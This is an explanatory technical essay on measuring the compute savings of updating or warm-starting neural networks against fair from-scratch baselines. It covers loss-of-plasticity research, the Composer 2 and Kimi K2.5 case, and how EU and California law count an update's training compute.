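A fair from-scratch run uses a learning rate tuned for that run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for language models made a 100-million-parameter baseline train up to twice as fast. Many published claims of a twofold speed-up were therefore due to weak baselines. Against well-tuned baselines, the best new optimizers were at most 1.4 times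 as fast, and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence for warm starts in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*. They widened small networks and searched a dense grid of settings for both warm-started and from-scratch training. The more they enlarged the network, the closer the best from-scratch loss came to the best warm-started losses. Settings copied from the small network worked fairly well for one warm-start method but increasingly badly for the from-scratch run, so without the search they could have reported a gain that tuning would remove.

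A fair from-scratch run has a learning-rate schedule that ends when the comparison ends. If a 60-hour update is compared with a 100-hour from-scratch run at hour 60, the from-scratch run still has a high learning rate, and its loss is higher than that of a run planned for 60 hours. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found this mistake in several papers on efficient training. They gave every method a fixed time budget and a schedule that fitted it. On T5, a language model, stacking trained layers scored 38.9 with a six-hour budget, while the baseline scored 34.2. With 24 hours, stacking again scored 38.9, but the baseline scored 39.5.

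A warmup-stable-decay schedule reduces the compute needed to train a separate baseline for every budget. *Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026) compares Icelandic language models at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter. The longest run saves its weights at 8.5, 17 and 34 tokens per parameter, and a short branch from each saved copy decays the learning rate to finish at 10, 20 or 40. The main run and its three branches process 90.5 tokens per parameter in total, compared with 150 for four separate runs.

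A from-scratch run should match the warm-started run in everything except its starting weights. An earlier Icelandic comparison could not isolate the effect of a warm start, because the warm-started model also differed from the others in vocabulary, training data, size and training length. Einarsson uses English models of the same shape as the Icelandic ones and converts them to the Icelandic vocabulary, so that only the starting weights differ. The English models had still learned from text that the from-scratch runs never saw. This is fair if the developer can download such a model, but it measures the combined value of the weights and the data behind them. When a developer updates its own model, the from-scratch run should get all the data used in both stages of the update.

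Both the update and the from-scratch run should include any improvement that helps both, such as a better regulariser, cleaner data or a new optimizer. The 5.32 and 4.34 above differ for this reason.

A fair comparison uses several seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Kaddour and colleagues used three. After 24 hours, layer stacking beat the baseline by 1.1 points on GLUE, a set of language tests, but the baseline's standard deviation across seeds was also 1.1 points. Verwimp and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. Repeating runs is harder with large models, and Einarsson used two training seeds for the three smallest sizes but only one for the larger ones.

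### What to test besides average accuracy

An average over old and new data can hide forgetting. If 70% of the test pictures come from old categories, a model that scores 70% on those and about 57% on the new ones averages 66%, and so does a model that scores 60% on the old and 80% on the new. A developer replacing a working product would probably not accept the second model, because its accuracy on the old categories may have dropped. Verwimp and colleagues report only the combined accuracy, so we can't rule out that their faster training came with this kind of forgetting.

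Rare cases need their own test set. If 1% of the test examples are rare cases and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, average accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. This check is especially important for the best update in Verwimp and colleagues' experiments, because it samples the hardest 10% of old examples a tenth as often as ordinary ones. Some of those hard examples are mislabelled or unlearnable, but others may be rare and important.

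The gap between two models can also depend on the quality measure. In experiments by He and colleagues, the best from-scratch detector beat the best warm-started one by 0.2 points on average precision, but by 1.0 when a box counted only if it closely overlapped the object.

Finally, the existing model's training data may include questions from the test. Einarsson's largest warm-started model scored 78.7 on an Icelandic reasoning test, compared with 59.2 for a model trained from scratch. But the English model it started from had been trained on 30,000 questions and their answers from the English version of that test, so Einarsson leaves the warm-started model out of the ranking for this task.

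### Errors to look for in a published comparison

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Baseline read before its schedule ends | The from-scratch curve stops, or the comparison line crosses it, before the final drop in loss |
| Baseline longer than necessary | The from-scratch curve is flat for thousands of steps, but the saving uses its full length |
| Untuned baseline | Both routes have the same learning rate, and the paper gives no search range |
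| Improvements on one side only | The table adds techniques to the update row by row but has no matching from-scratch results |
| Unequal targets | The table gives L99 for the update but not for the from-scratch run |
| Lucky crossing | Each method has one curve without error bars, and the curves meet again after the marked crossing |
| Steps of unequal cost | The horizontal axis shows steps or epochs, but batch size, model size or dataset differs |
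| Hidden forgetting | The only score is an average over old and new data |

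## Deciding whether the existing model's own cost counts

Even against a fair from-scratch run, the same update can look like a saving or a loss, depending on whether the comparison includes the existing model's training. The picture team's update takes 260,000 steps, fewer than the 400,000 of the shorter from-scratch run. Including the 500,000 steps that trained the existing model raises the update's total to 760,000.

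### When to ignore the cost and when to charge it

The team should use the update-only cost when deciding on the next run. The 500,000 steps are a sunk cost that the team can't recover either way, so they don't favour either option. The same applies to downloaded weights. *μpscaling small models* lists four earlier papers on enlarging networks that also left out the base model's cost.

Only past costs are sunk, so the comparison should include anything the developer still has to spend on licensing the weights, converting them to a new format or searching for settings that suit them.

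If a team hasn't trained any model yet, none of the training cost is sunk. Suppose the team already has all 1.3 million pictures. Training on the first million and then updating would take 760,000 steps to reach an accuracy that a single run reaches in 400,000. But if the team needs a working model this year and a better one next year, it has to train the first model either way. Updating that model then takes 16% fewer steps in total than training twice from scratch (760,000 instead of 900,000). The existing model's cost therefore counts against reuse only if the developer would not otherwise have trained that model.

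A researcher who proposes a complete training method should count the full cost, because otherwise anyone could report a speed-up by relabelling part of a run. A developer could stop a from-scratch run after 99% of its steps, call the result the existing model, and call the last 1% an update. The update-only cost would then be 1% of the cost of training from scratch, although the developer has saved nothing.

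An estimate of an industry's total spending must count every training run exactly once, plus the development work behind the final runs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models.

### One widened network, four speed-ups

In the largest experiment in *μpscaling small models*, the researchers trained a GPT-2 language model, doubled its width, and continued training until its loss matched the final loss of a from-scratch run at the larger size. The from-scratch run took 37.9 million TFLOP (trillions of FLOP). The base model took 10.6 million and the widened model another 6.5 million. The researchers also used 19.7 million for 25 short-width trial runs to find a good learning rate and a good amount of random noise to add to the copied weights.

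Which of these costs count depends on what the developer already has.

| The developer already has | Costs still to pay | Total (million TFLOP) | Speed-up over from-scratch run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and settings | Widened run | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Settings only | Base model and widened run | 17.2 | 2.2 |
| Base model only | Trial runs and widened run | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| Neither | All three | 36.8 | 1.03 |

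A developer who downloads a base model and has never widened one before can therefore expect a speed-up closer to 1.4 than to 5.8. The paper reports the compute for the base model and for the trial runs separately, and together they offset nearly all of the saving.

That last figure is probably too pessimistic for larger projects. The paper describes its 25 trials as a conservative upper bound, and a developer can reuse the settings for later models. As the final network grows, the trials also take less compute relative to training it, because the developer can keep running them on a small network. Running the same 25 trials at full width would have taken about 950 million TFLOP, or 25 times as much compute as the from-scratch run.

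The paper gives similar tallies for an image classifier (a ResNet) and for a small network that predicts forest types from map data, which the researchers trained with two optimizers, SGD and AdamW. The figures below leave out the trial runs.

| Network | Base model (TFLOP) | Widened run (TFLOP) | From scratch (TFLOP) | Speed-up, base free | Speed-up, base charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types, SGD | 740 | 598 | 11,326 | 18.9 | 8.5 |
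| Forest types, AdamW | 740 | 3,031 | 11,326 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| ResNet | 66,547 | 132,985 | 265,970 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 | 10,615,488 | 6,539,099 | 37,929,809 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Including the base model's cost matters most when the update's cost is small by comparison. For GPT-2, the base model accounts for 62% of the full cost, and including it cuts the speed-up by more than half. For the forest network with AdamW, the base model accounts for only 20%, and including it barely changes the speed-up.

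The ResNet figures in the table need caution because the researchers matched the runs on training loss. On held-out images, the from-scratch network had a lower loss and higher accuracy than the widened one. A developer who wants an accurate classifier therefore can't conclude from these runs that widening saves anything, whether or not the base model's training is counted. The paper warns against relying on widening where training and held-out results diverge. The GPT-2 result is stronger, since the widened model also finished with a lower loss on held-out text. However, both GPT-2 runs kept a constant learning rate. If the from-scratch run had ended with a decay, it would probably have reached a lower loss, which would have been harder for the widened model to match.

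### Sharing the cost among several uses

According to *μpscaling small models*, counting all of the base model's training compute toward one update is appropriate only if the developer trained the base solely for that update and used it once. If the base is also useful as a product or as the starting point for several larger models, its compute can be divided among those uses. Counting half of it toward the widened GPT-2 model gives a total of 11.8 million TFLOP and a speed-up of 3.2. Counting a quarter gives a total of 9.2 million TFLOP and a speed-up of 4.1.

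Dividing the base model's training compute among the developers who reuse it is most useful when there are many of them. Suppose training a base model takes 100 units of compute and ten developers each use 20 units to update it, for a total of 300. If every developer leaves out the base model's compute, their reports add up to 200 units. If every developer includes all of it, the reports add up to 1,200, because the base model is counted ten times. If each includes a tenth of it, each reports 30 units and the reports add up to the correct total of 300.

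The speed-ups differ just as widely. If training from scratch would cost each developer 110 units, it costs 5.5 times as much as an update when the base is free, and 3.7 times as much when each developer bears a tenth of the base's cost. When each developer bears the whole cost, an update costs 120 units, slightly more than training from scratch.

Sharing the existing model's training cost among its updates requires a rule for setting the shares. Equal shares assign as much of the cost to a weekend experiment as to a major product. Shares based on the compute of each update avoid that, but assign more of the existing model's cost to developers who did more of the work themselves. For public weights, nobody knows the number of users in advance, and each new user lowers the share of all the earlier ones.

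A developer that knows which models it needs can compare the total compute of each plan, without deciding how much of the existing model's training to count toward the new one. If it needs both sizes of GPT-2, training the small one and widening it takes 17.2 million TFLOP, while training both from scratch takes 48.5 million, 2.8 times as much.

### Composer 2, Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5

In the widening experiments, the base model cost about as much as the update, or more, in two of the four cases. Some commercial updates, however, cost far more than the model they start from.

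Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers, released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users discovered this, Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter came from the base model, but news reports disagree about what it was a quarter of. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) describe it as a quarter of the compute behind the model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead describes it as a quarter of the pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

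The difference matters because Cursor also used a great deal of reinforcement learning, which is not pretraining. The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes both stages but doesn't give the split of compute between them and the base model. A quarter of all compute is still the much more likely meaning. The Decoder attributes the other three quarters partly to fine-tuning, which would make no sense if the total were only pretraining. Cursor's later figures for Composer 2.5 also include reinforcement learning in the total.

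VentureBeat also mentions a "4x scale-up" in training compute, which is ambiguous in another way. Synopticon Research points out in an unofficial cost estimate that either the total or Cursor's own training may be four times the base. The base's share would be 25% in the first case and 20% in the second, so Robinson's figure fits the first.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute went to Cursor's own training, which leaves 15% for the base model. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) describes a chart from Cursor that splits the 15% into 7.5% for Kimi K2 and 7.5% for the training that turned it into Kimi K2.5.

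Kimi K2.5 was made by training Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token, so the update took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. If the split in the chart is right, the original training run took about the same amount of compute.

A full-cost count has to go back to random weights because the existing model may itself be an update. Kimi K2.5 is one, and counting only its latest stage would put its share of Composer 2.5's training cost at 8% instead of 15%.

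These figures allow a rough estimate of the compute behind each model. The Kimi base took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base's share of all compute | 25% | 15% |
| Full cost (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor's own training (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Full cost relative to update-only cost | 1.33 | 1.18 |

The estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. Synopticon Research puts the total training compute of Composer 2 at 1.4–1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is unclear whether Cursor's shares include the compute used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which ran on separate machines through a partner, Fireworks AI. Part of Cursor's training used 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which suitable processors handle faster, so the split might be different in dollars.

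Cursor hasn't published a from-scratch run for comparison, so neither share measures how much it saved. If a from-scratch run had to repeat every stage, reuse saved 25% of the compute for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5. Reuse saved less if Cursor could have trained a specialised coding model without repeating all of Kimi's general training.

The base model's share of compute is also a poor guide to how much it contributes to the final model's ability. In Cursor's own tests, the extra training that turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 produced a modest gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in several languages, from 65.1 to 73.7. The same training produced a very large gain on CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor's engineers, from 36.0 to 61.3.

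Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. By the estimates above, all the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 would be only 1.5% of that budget, so reusing the model would save little compute. The new model is also much larger than Composer 2.5, which would make the old weights harder to reuse.

### How the law counts an update's compute

Legislators have also had to decide whether to count the existing model's training compute, because some of their rules for AI developers apply only above a training compute threshold. The European Union uses both counts, with and without the existing model's compute, for different purposes.

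Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document how the model works and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The new provider then has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

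The smaller LLM-jp-4 model took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the limit for another company would be a third of that, or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. To become a provider, the company would have to train on more than 3.5 trillion tokens, compared with the original 10.5 trillion.

According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took should use a substitute limit. This is one third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one third of 10²⁵ for one legally classed as posing systemic risk. The substitute can make the test much stricter. For example, updating the smaller LLM-jp-4 model on one trillion tokens would take about 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than 10% of the original compute but above the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10²².

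The one-third test doesn't apply to the company that made the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that any later training by the original provider, however large, counts as part of the same model. Moonshot's update to Kimi K2 therefore did not create a new model under the guidelines, even though it seems to have used about as much compute as the original. Cursor's training for Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the base model, which is nine times the limit for an outside company. The test determines who is responsible for a model and is not a general measure of how much an update changed it.

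For systemic risk, the AI Act counts the compute used to train the existing model as well as the update. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the law presumes such a risk when cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot used another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to update Kimi K2.5, the update alone would be half the threshold, but the total would exceed it, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

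California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also counts the existing model's training compute. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then makes three updates of 10²⁵ each passes the threshold with the third update, although no single run does. If only updates were counted, a developer could stay below the threshold indefinitely by dividing its training into stages. On the rough estimates above, Composer 2.5 is below the threshold at 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its successor, with ten times the compute, would be well above it.

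## Why a trained network can be a slow starting point

However a developer counts the compute spent on the existing model, an update saves compute only if it needs less training than a from-scratch run of the same quality. Updates to image classifiers often don't meet this condition, even though trained weights start with a lower loss. The trained network fits the enlarged dataset quickly but stays less accurate on images outside the training set than a network that started from random weights.

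### Half the data first, then all of it

The standard demonstration comes from Ash and Adams. They trained a network on a random half of an image dataset until it stopped improving, then continued training it on the full dataset. They compared this warm-started network with one trained on the full dataset from random weights. The datasets were CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10, a similar set with only 10 categories; and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The models were ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network; a simpler three-layer perceptron; and logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Each cell below shows accuracy on held-out images, first for the network trained from scratch and then for the warm-started one.

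| Network and optimizer | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2 / 51.7 | 89.4 / 87.5 | 18.2 / 15.5 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0 / 74.4 | 93.6 / 93.5 | 41.4 / 35.0 |
| Perceptron, SGD | 39.0 / 37.4 | 76.5 / 75.4 | 10.3 / 9.4 |
| Perceptron, Adam | 39.4 / 36.1 | 76.7 / 69.4 | 11.6 / 9.9 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5 / 39.6 | 28.0 / 28.0 | 16.9 / 16.3 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8 / 33.3 | 22.4 / 22.2 | 10.2 / 9.9 |

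Every ResNet and perceptron did worse on held-out data with the warm start, though on SVHN the gap was sometimes tiny. The gap did not appear in training accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 run with 350 epochs on half the data and 350 more on all of it, the warm-started ResNet reached the same near-perfect training accuracy as the one trained from scratch.

For a ResNet trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, continuing from a trained network lost about half the gain from extra data. The network scored 70.5 after training on half the data. Adding the other half raised the score by 7.5 points for a network trained from scratch, but by only 3.9 for the one that continued.

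Starting from a trained model barely harms logistic regression because its loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley. The starting point affects how long training takes but hardly affects where it ends. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and solutions that fit the training data perfectly can differ in how well they generalise.

In one set of ResNet runs, the warm start took 13.6 minutes and reached 50.8%, while training from scratch took 34.0 minutes and reached 55.2%. The warm start was 2.5 times as fast but produced a less accurate model, so it has no L100 speed-up. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the accuracy gap but lost the time saving. The final weights in those runs had little correlation with the starting weights, which suggests that the network had mostly lost its earlier training and learned again. Adding random noise to the old weights was worse still. The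 largest amount raised accuracy to 54.4%, but training took 165 minutes.

The gap grows when the first dataset is a smaller share of the whole. It also grew when Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 pictures and continued from the previous weights each time. This procedure is closer to how a business would update a model. They saw the same pattern with a recurrent network that classified film reviews, so it isn't limited to pictures.

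### Proposed causes

Researchers call this problem loss of plasticity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two forms: a network may become unable to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but generalise badly. The half-then-all experiment shows the second form. Both differ from forgetting old examples.

One possible cause is that old and new pictures contribute unequally to the gradient. A picture that the network already classifies confidently has a loss near zero and hardly moves the weights, so the new pictures dominate the start of an update. In a from-scratch run, all the pictures contribute from the beginning. Ash and Adams measured a wide gap between the gradients from old and new pictures, using a small learning rate to make it visible. But Verwimp and colleagues found that in their CIFAR-100 update the gap disappeared after about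 100 of 39,100 steps. The imbalance could still push the network in a bad direction early on, but it is unlikely to slow training throughout the update.

*DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to memorisation early in training. A picture of a cat contains features that recur in other cat pictures, such as a face, and noise that doesn't, such as the patch of grass behind the cat. A network can fit the picture using either. In the paper's theoretical model, the network learns a feature only if enough of the pictures it hasn't yet fitted contain it, and it fits the remaining pictures by memorising their noise.

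Suppose a feature appears in 2% of pictures, and to learn it a network needs 25 examples that it hasn't already fitted. The first 1,000 pictures contain only 20, so the network memorises them. When another 1,000 pictures arrive, a new network trained on all 2,000 has 40 examples and learns the feature. The warm-started network has already fitted the first 20, which no longer produce a gradient, so it can learn only from the 20 new ones and memorises those too. It finishes training sooner because it has less left to fit, but it ends up less accurate, as in the experiments.

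Shin and colleagues tested this by varying how long a network trained on half of CIFAR-10 before it got the rest. A short first phase did no harm, but accuracy suffered once the network had passed about 50% training accuracy in that phase, when memorisation would be starting. On ImageNet, a first phase of 30 epochs did no harm, but longer ones did. Ash and Adams saw damage after only a few epochs, so it is unsettled how early the harm begins. Shin and colleagues also cite a surprising earlier result that training first on randomly labelled pictures does less harm than training first on a small, correctly labelled subset. This fits their account, because correcting the labels gives the old pictures a large loss again, so they contribute to the gradient again.

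Other explanations concern damage that builds up over many updates. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero and it stops learning. Over 800 digit-recognition tasks, up to a quarter of the units stopped learning this way. The weights also grew steadily, and more of the units became redundant.

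Growing weights can slow learning even when every unit is active. In a layer followed by normalisation, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, doubling all the weights leaves the result unchanged but halves the gradient. Under plain SGD, each step is then half as large while the weights are twice as large, so the relative change per step falls to a quarter.

In the same study, Dohare and colleagues trained a ResNet on five CIFAR-100 categories, then added five more at a time while keeping all the old pictures. Up to about 40 categories, the updated network did better than one retrained from scratch, but by 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower. Both networks trained for 200 epochs at each stage, so updating didn't save any training either. The accuracy gap disappeared with continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few of the least-used units to random weights,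 about one every 200 steps in the network's last layer.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta et al., 2025) offers a more general theory, in which training leads the weights into regions that gradient descent can't leave. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical under ordinary training. According to the theory, the compression that helps a network generalise on a fixed dataset also pushes it towards such regions.

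Memorisation seems to best explain slow training in a single update with more data of the same kind. Shin and colleagues found that reviving dead units didn't help in that case, so dead units probably matter more in long series of updates. Researchers haven't agreed on one cause. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) lists inactive units, unstable optimizers and memorisation, and *FIRE* (2026) adds shifts in the inputs that units receive.

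### How much depends on the training recipe

Most experiments that show a large gap for a single update use a minimal training recipe. Ash and Adams kept the learning rate constant and didn't use data augmentation, which slightly alters each picture, for instance by cropping or flipping it, every time the network trains on it. Augmentation makes individual pictures harder to memorise. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports that under standard recipes, including augmentation, warm-starting does not reduce accuracy.

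Verwimp and colleagues, who cropped and flipped their images, found mostly similar results. Across five datasets, the peak accuracy of a plain update, with no special changes, ranged from 2.0 points below that of the from-scratch run to 0.3 points above it. Equal accuracy does not guarantee a saving in compute. In the one case where the plain update matched the from-scratch run, it was only 1.02 times as fast.

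A trained network can also be a poor starting point if its learning rate has fallen too low. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the data, before giving it the rest. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, so it was about 0.005 after 100 epochs on the subset. Continuing at that rate left accuracy well below that of a network trained from scratch, while resetting the rate to 0.1 closed the gap completely. However, every warm-started network then trained on the full data for 160 epochs, as long as the from-scratch network, so the reset restored accuracy without shortening training.

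A better training recipe may not be enough for a long series of updates. Dohare and colleagues used augmentation and weight decay and restarted the learning-rate schedule at every stage, but their network still fell behind one trained from scratch.

### Four changes to the update

Verwimp and colleagues tried to make the update faster as well as accurate, using four changes.

They began with shrink-and-perturb, a method from Ash and Adams that changes the weights once, before the update starts:

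starting weight = 0.4 × old weight + 0.001 × new random weight.

Shrinking the weights reduces the network's confidence while mostly preserving its answers. In a simple network with three layers, multiplying every weight by 0.4 multiplies the outputs by 0.4³ = 0.064. Suppose the network chooses between two categories for an old picture, and the correct category's output is 5 higher than the other's. Its probability is then 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. After shrinking, the difference is 0.32, the probability 0.58 and the loss 0.55. The network still gives the right answer, but the picture now has about 80 times the loss and contributes to the gradient again. The scaling is exact only for networks without bias terms or batch normalisation, though Ash and Adams found that a ResNet also tolerates a lot of shrinking. When they added pictures 1,000 at a time, a factor of 0.6 matched the accuracy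 of training from scratch in much less time.

The next change is the regulariser from the baseline comparison, a penalty on distance from the initial random weights:

training loss = ordinary loss + 0.01 × sum of (current weight − initial weight)².

A weight that started at 0.1 and is now 0.6 adds 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the loss. The pull back on the weight grows in proportion to its distance from 0.1. Ordinary weight decay pulls towards zero instead, and it worked less well in these tests. The developer has to keep the original random weights or the seed that produced them.

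The third change is to sample the easiest 10% and the hardest 10% of the old pictures a tenth as often as the other old pictures. To identify them, the developer records how often the network classifies each picture correctly at the end of an epoch during the first training run. A picture classified correctly in 49 of 50 epochs scores 0.98, and the network has little left to learn from it, while one classified correctly only once scores 0.02 and may be mislabelled. With 35,000 old pictures, this sampling has the same effect on the mix as cutting them to 28,700, and it raises the new pictures' share of a batch from 30% to about 34%. Sampling old and new pictures in equal numbers made no difference.

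Finally, the researchers shortened the learning-rate schedule so that the rate reached its minimum after about 9,800 steps, a quarter of the usual 39,100. They did this because the update's loss levels off much earlier than a from-scratch run's and later rises as the network overfits.

The table shows each change alone and in combination for the CIFAR-100 update from 70 to 100 categories. All speed-ups are L100, relative to the plain from-scratch run, and a dash means the network never reached that run's accuracy.

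| Changes | Update: accuracy | Update: speed-up | From scratch: accuracy | From scratch: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.26 | – | 65.92 | 1.00 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 66.43 | 1.20 | 65.06 | – |
| Penalty | 68.60 | 1.66 | 67.90 | 1.51 |
| Sampling | 66.65 | 1.31 | 66.61 | 1.31 |
| Quarter-length schedule | 64.15 | – | 63.72 | – |
| Shrink-and-perturb, penalty | 68.91 | 1.82 | 68.01 | 1.54 |
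| Shrink-and-perturb, sampling | 66.76 | 2.53 | 66.61 | 1.31 |
| Penalty, sampling | 68.86 | 1.69 | 68.30 | 1.49 |
| First three together | 69.47 | 1.84 | 68.31 | 1.52 |
| All four | 68.26 | 5.32 | 63.74 | – |

Reusing the trained model saves surprisingly little until the schedule is shortened. The sampling rule speeds up updating and training from scratch equally, and with the first three changes the update is only 1.2 times as fast as a from-scratch run with the same changes (1.84/1.52). Most of the saving comes from the shorter schedule, which fails on its own. The other changes apparently raise the update's accuracy enough that it can lose a point to the shorter schedule and still pass the target. It is hard to explain why adding the penalty to shrink-and-perturb with sampling lowers the speed-up from 2.53 to 1.84.

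Researchers disagree about whether the penalty helps. Shin and colleagues found it ineffective when they added data of the same kind in 50 portions. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeats the half-then-all test with 100 epochs per phase and reports that the penalty helped most small networks but not the larger VGG-16. Part of the benefit that Verwimp and colleagues found is ordinary regularisation, since the penalty also raised from-scratch accuracy by two points.

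The evidence for shrink-and-perturb is more consistent. Shin and colleagues compared it with their method, DASH, in the last of the 50 rounds on CIFAR-100. DASH shrinks a unit's weights less when they point in the direction that would still reduce the loss.

| Start of the last round | Accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 35.5 | 10,557 |
| Unchanged old weights | 25.1 | 1,173 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 50.1 | 4,926 |
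| DASH | 58.0 | 3,519 |

These gains are probably much larger than a developer would see in practice. The runs used no data augmentation, weight decay or learning-rate schedule, so the from-scratch baseline was weak. With a full modern training recipe, DASH came close to from-scratch accuracy but did not exceed it.

### Other datasets and repeated updates

Verwimp and colleagues repeated the test on four more datasets, using a half-length schedule for the update with all the changes. The Adaptiope images in this test are product photographs from a shopping site.

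| Dataset (old + new categories) | From scratch | Plain update | Update with all changes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8 + 2) | 83.32 | 81.37 | 84.33 | 2.92 |
| Adaptiope (100 + 23) | 74.59 | 74.93 | 76.75 | 2.24 |
| ImageNet-100 (80 + 20) | 62.34 | 62.21 | 66.26 | 3.09 |
| ImageNet-200 (180 + 20) | 55.16 | 53.50 | 58.54 | 2.75 |

With CIFAR-100 included, the plain update reached from-scratch accuracy on only one in five datasets, while the modified update did so on all of them, two to five times faster. When the new pictures were users' own snapshots of the same products, the plain update was nearly as fast as the modified one, and the modifications mainly improved final accuracy.

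Updating saves more when less of the data is new, because the existing model already handles more of the combined dataset. Against the stronger CIFAR-100 baseline with the penalty, an update with a half-length schedule was 2.65 times as fast when 10% of the categories were new, 2.56 at 30%, 2.37 at 50% and 2.30 at 70%. With a quarter-length schedule, the update was 4.47 times as fast at 10% and 4.34 at 30%, but missed the target at 50% and 70%.

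The share of new pictures affects the speed-up much less than it would if training effort were proportional to that share. In that case, the speed-up would be 10-fold with 10% new pictures and 1.4-fold with 70%. The update still passes over all the old pictures in every epoch, which limits the speed-up when few pictures are new. When most are new, the old weights probably help with the unfamiliar categories.

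In another experiment, the researchers started with 50 CIFAR-100 categories and made ten updates of five categories each. Every update was faster than a from-scratch run on the same categories, and the speed-up grew over the series. Some of that growth may be because new categories made up a smaller share of the total, falling from 9% in the first update to 5% in the last. The contrast with Dohare and colleagues' results suggests that a developer can update a network many times if each update includes measures to preserve plasticity.

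Such a series saves compute overall only if the developer needs the intermediate models, as with data that arrives in slices. This example assumes that compute is proportional to the number of categories and that every update takes half as much as the matching from-scratch run. The whole series then takes about half as much compute as training all eleven models from scratch, but more than four times as much as training only the last one.

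All of the speed-ups exclude the compute used to train the existing model and assume that the developer has kept all the old data. Verwimp and colleagues estimate that disks to store ImageNet-21k (about 1.1 terabytes) cost around a fiftieth as much as training a large model on it once, but privacy rules or licences may force a developer to delete data. Searching for good settings should take fairly little compute, since a wide range of shrinking factors and penalties gave similar results.

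The bigger uncertainty is whether these results hold at larger scale, since they come from small classifiers, mostly ResNet-18, trained for many epochs on at most 200 categories. Large language models usually train on most of their text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it, although heavily overtrained ones can also become slower to learn.

### How to recognise the problem

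A developer with this problem would see training accuracy climb quickly while test accuracy levels off early. If training accuracy rises slowly, the learning rate is a more likely cause, and falling accuracy on old categories suggests forgetting. The training curves can't show how accurate a fresh network would have been, so the developer needs to train at least one network from scratch on the same data, perhaps a smaller one.

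One such check is not enough for a long series of updates. The network in the study by Dohare and colleagues beat retraining for the first several updates, so a team that tested only those would have concluded that updating was safe. In *Deep Partial Updating*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2020) also found that a random start could give higher accuracy after several rounds of updating networks on remote devices.

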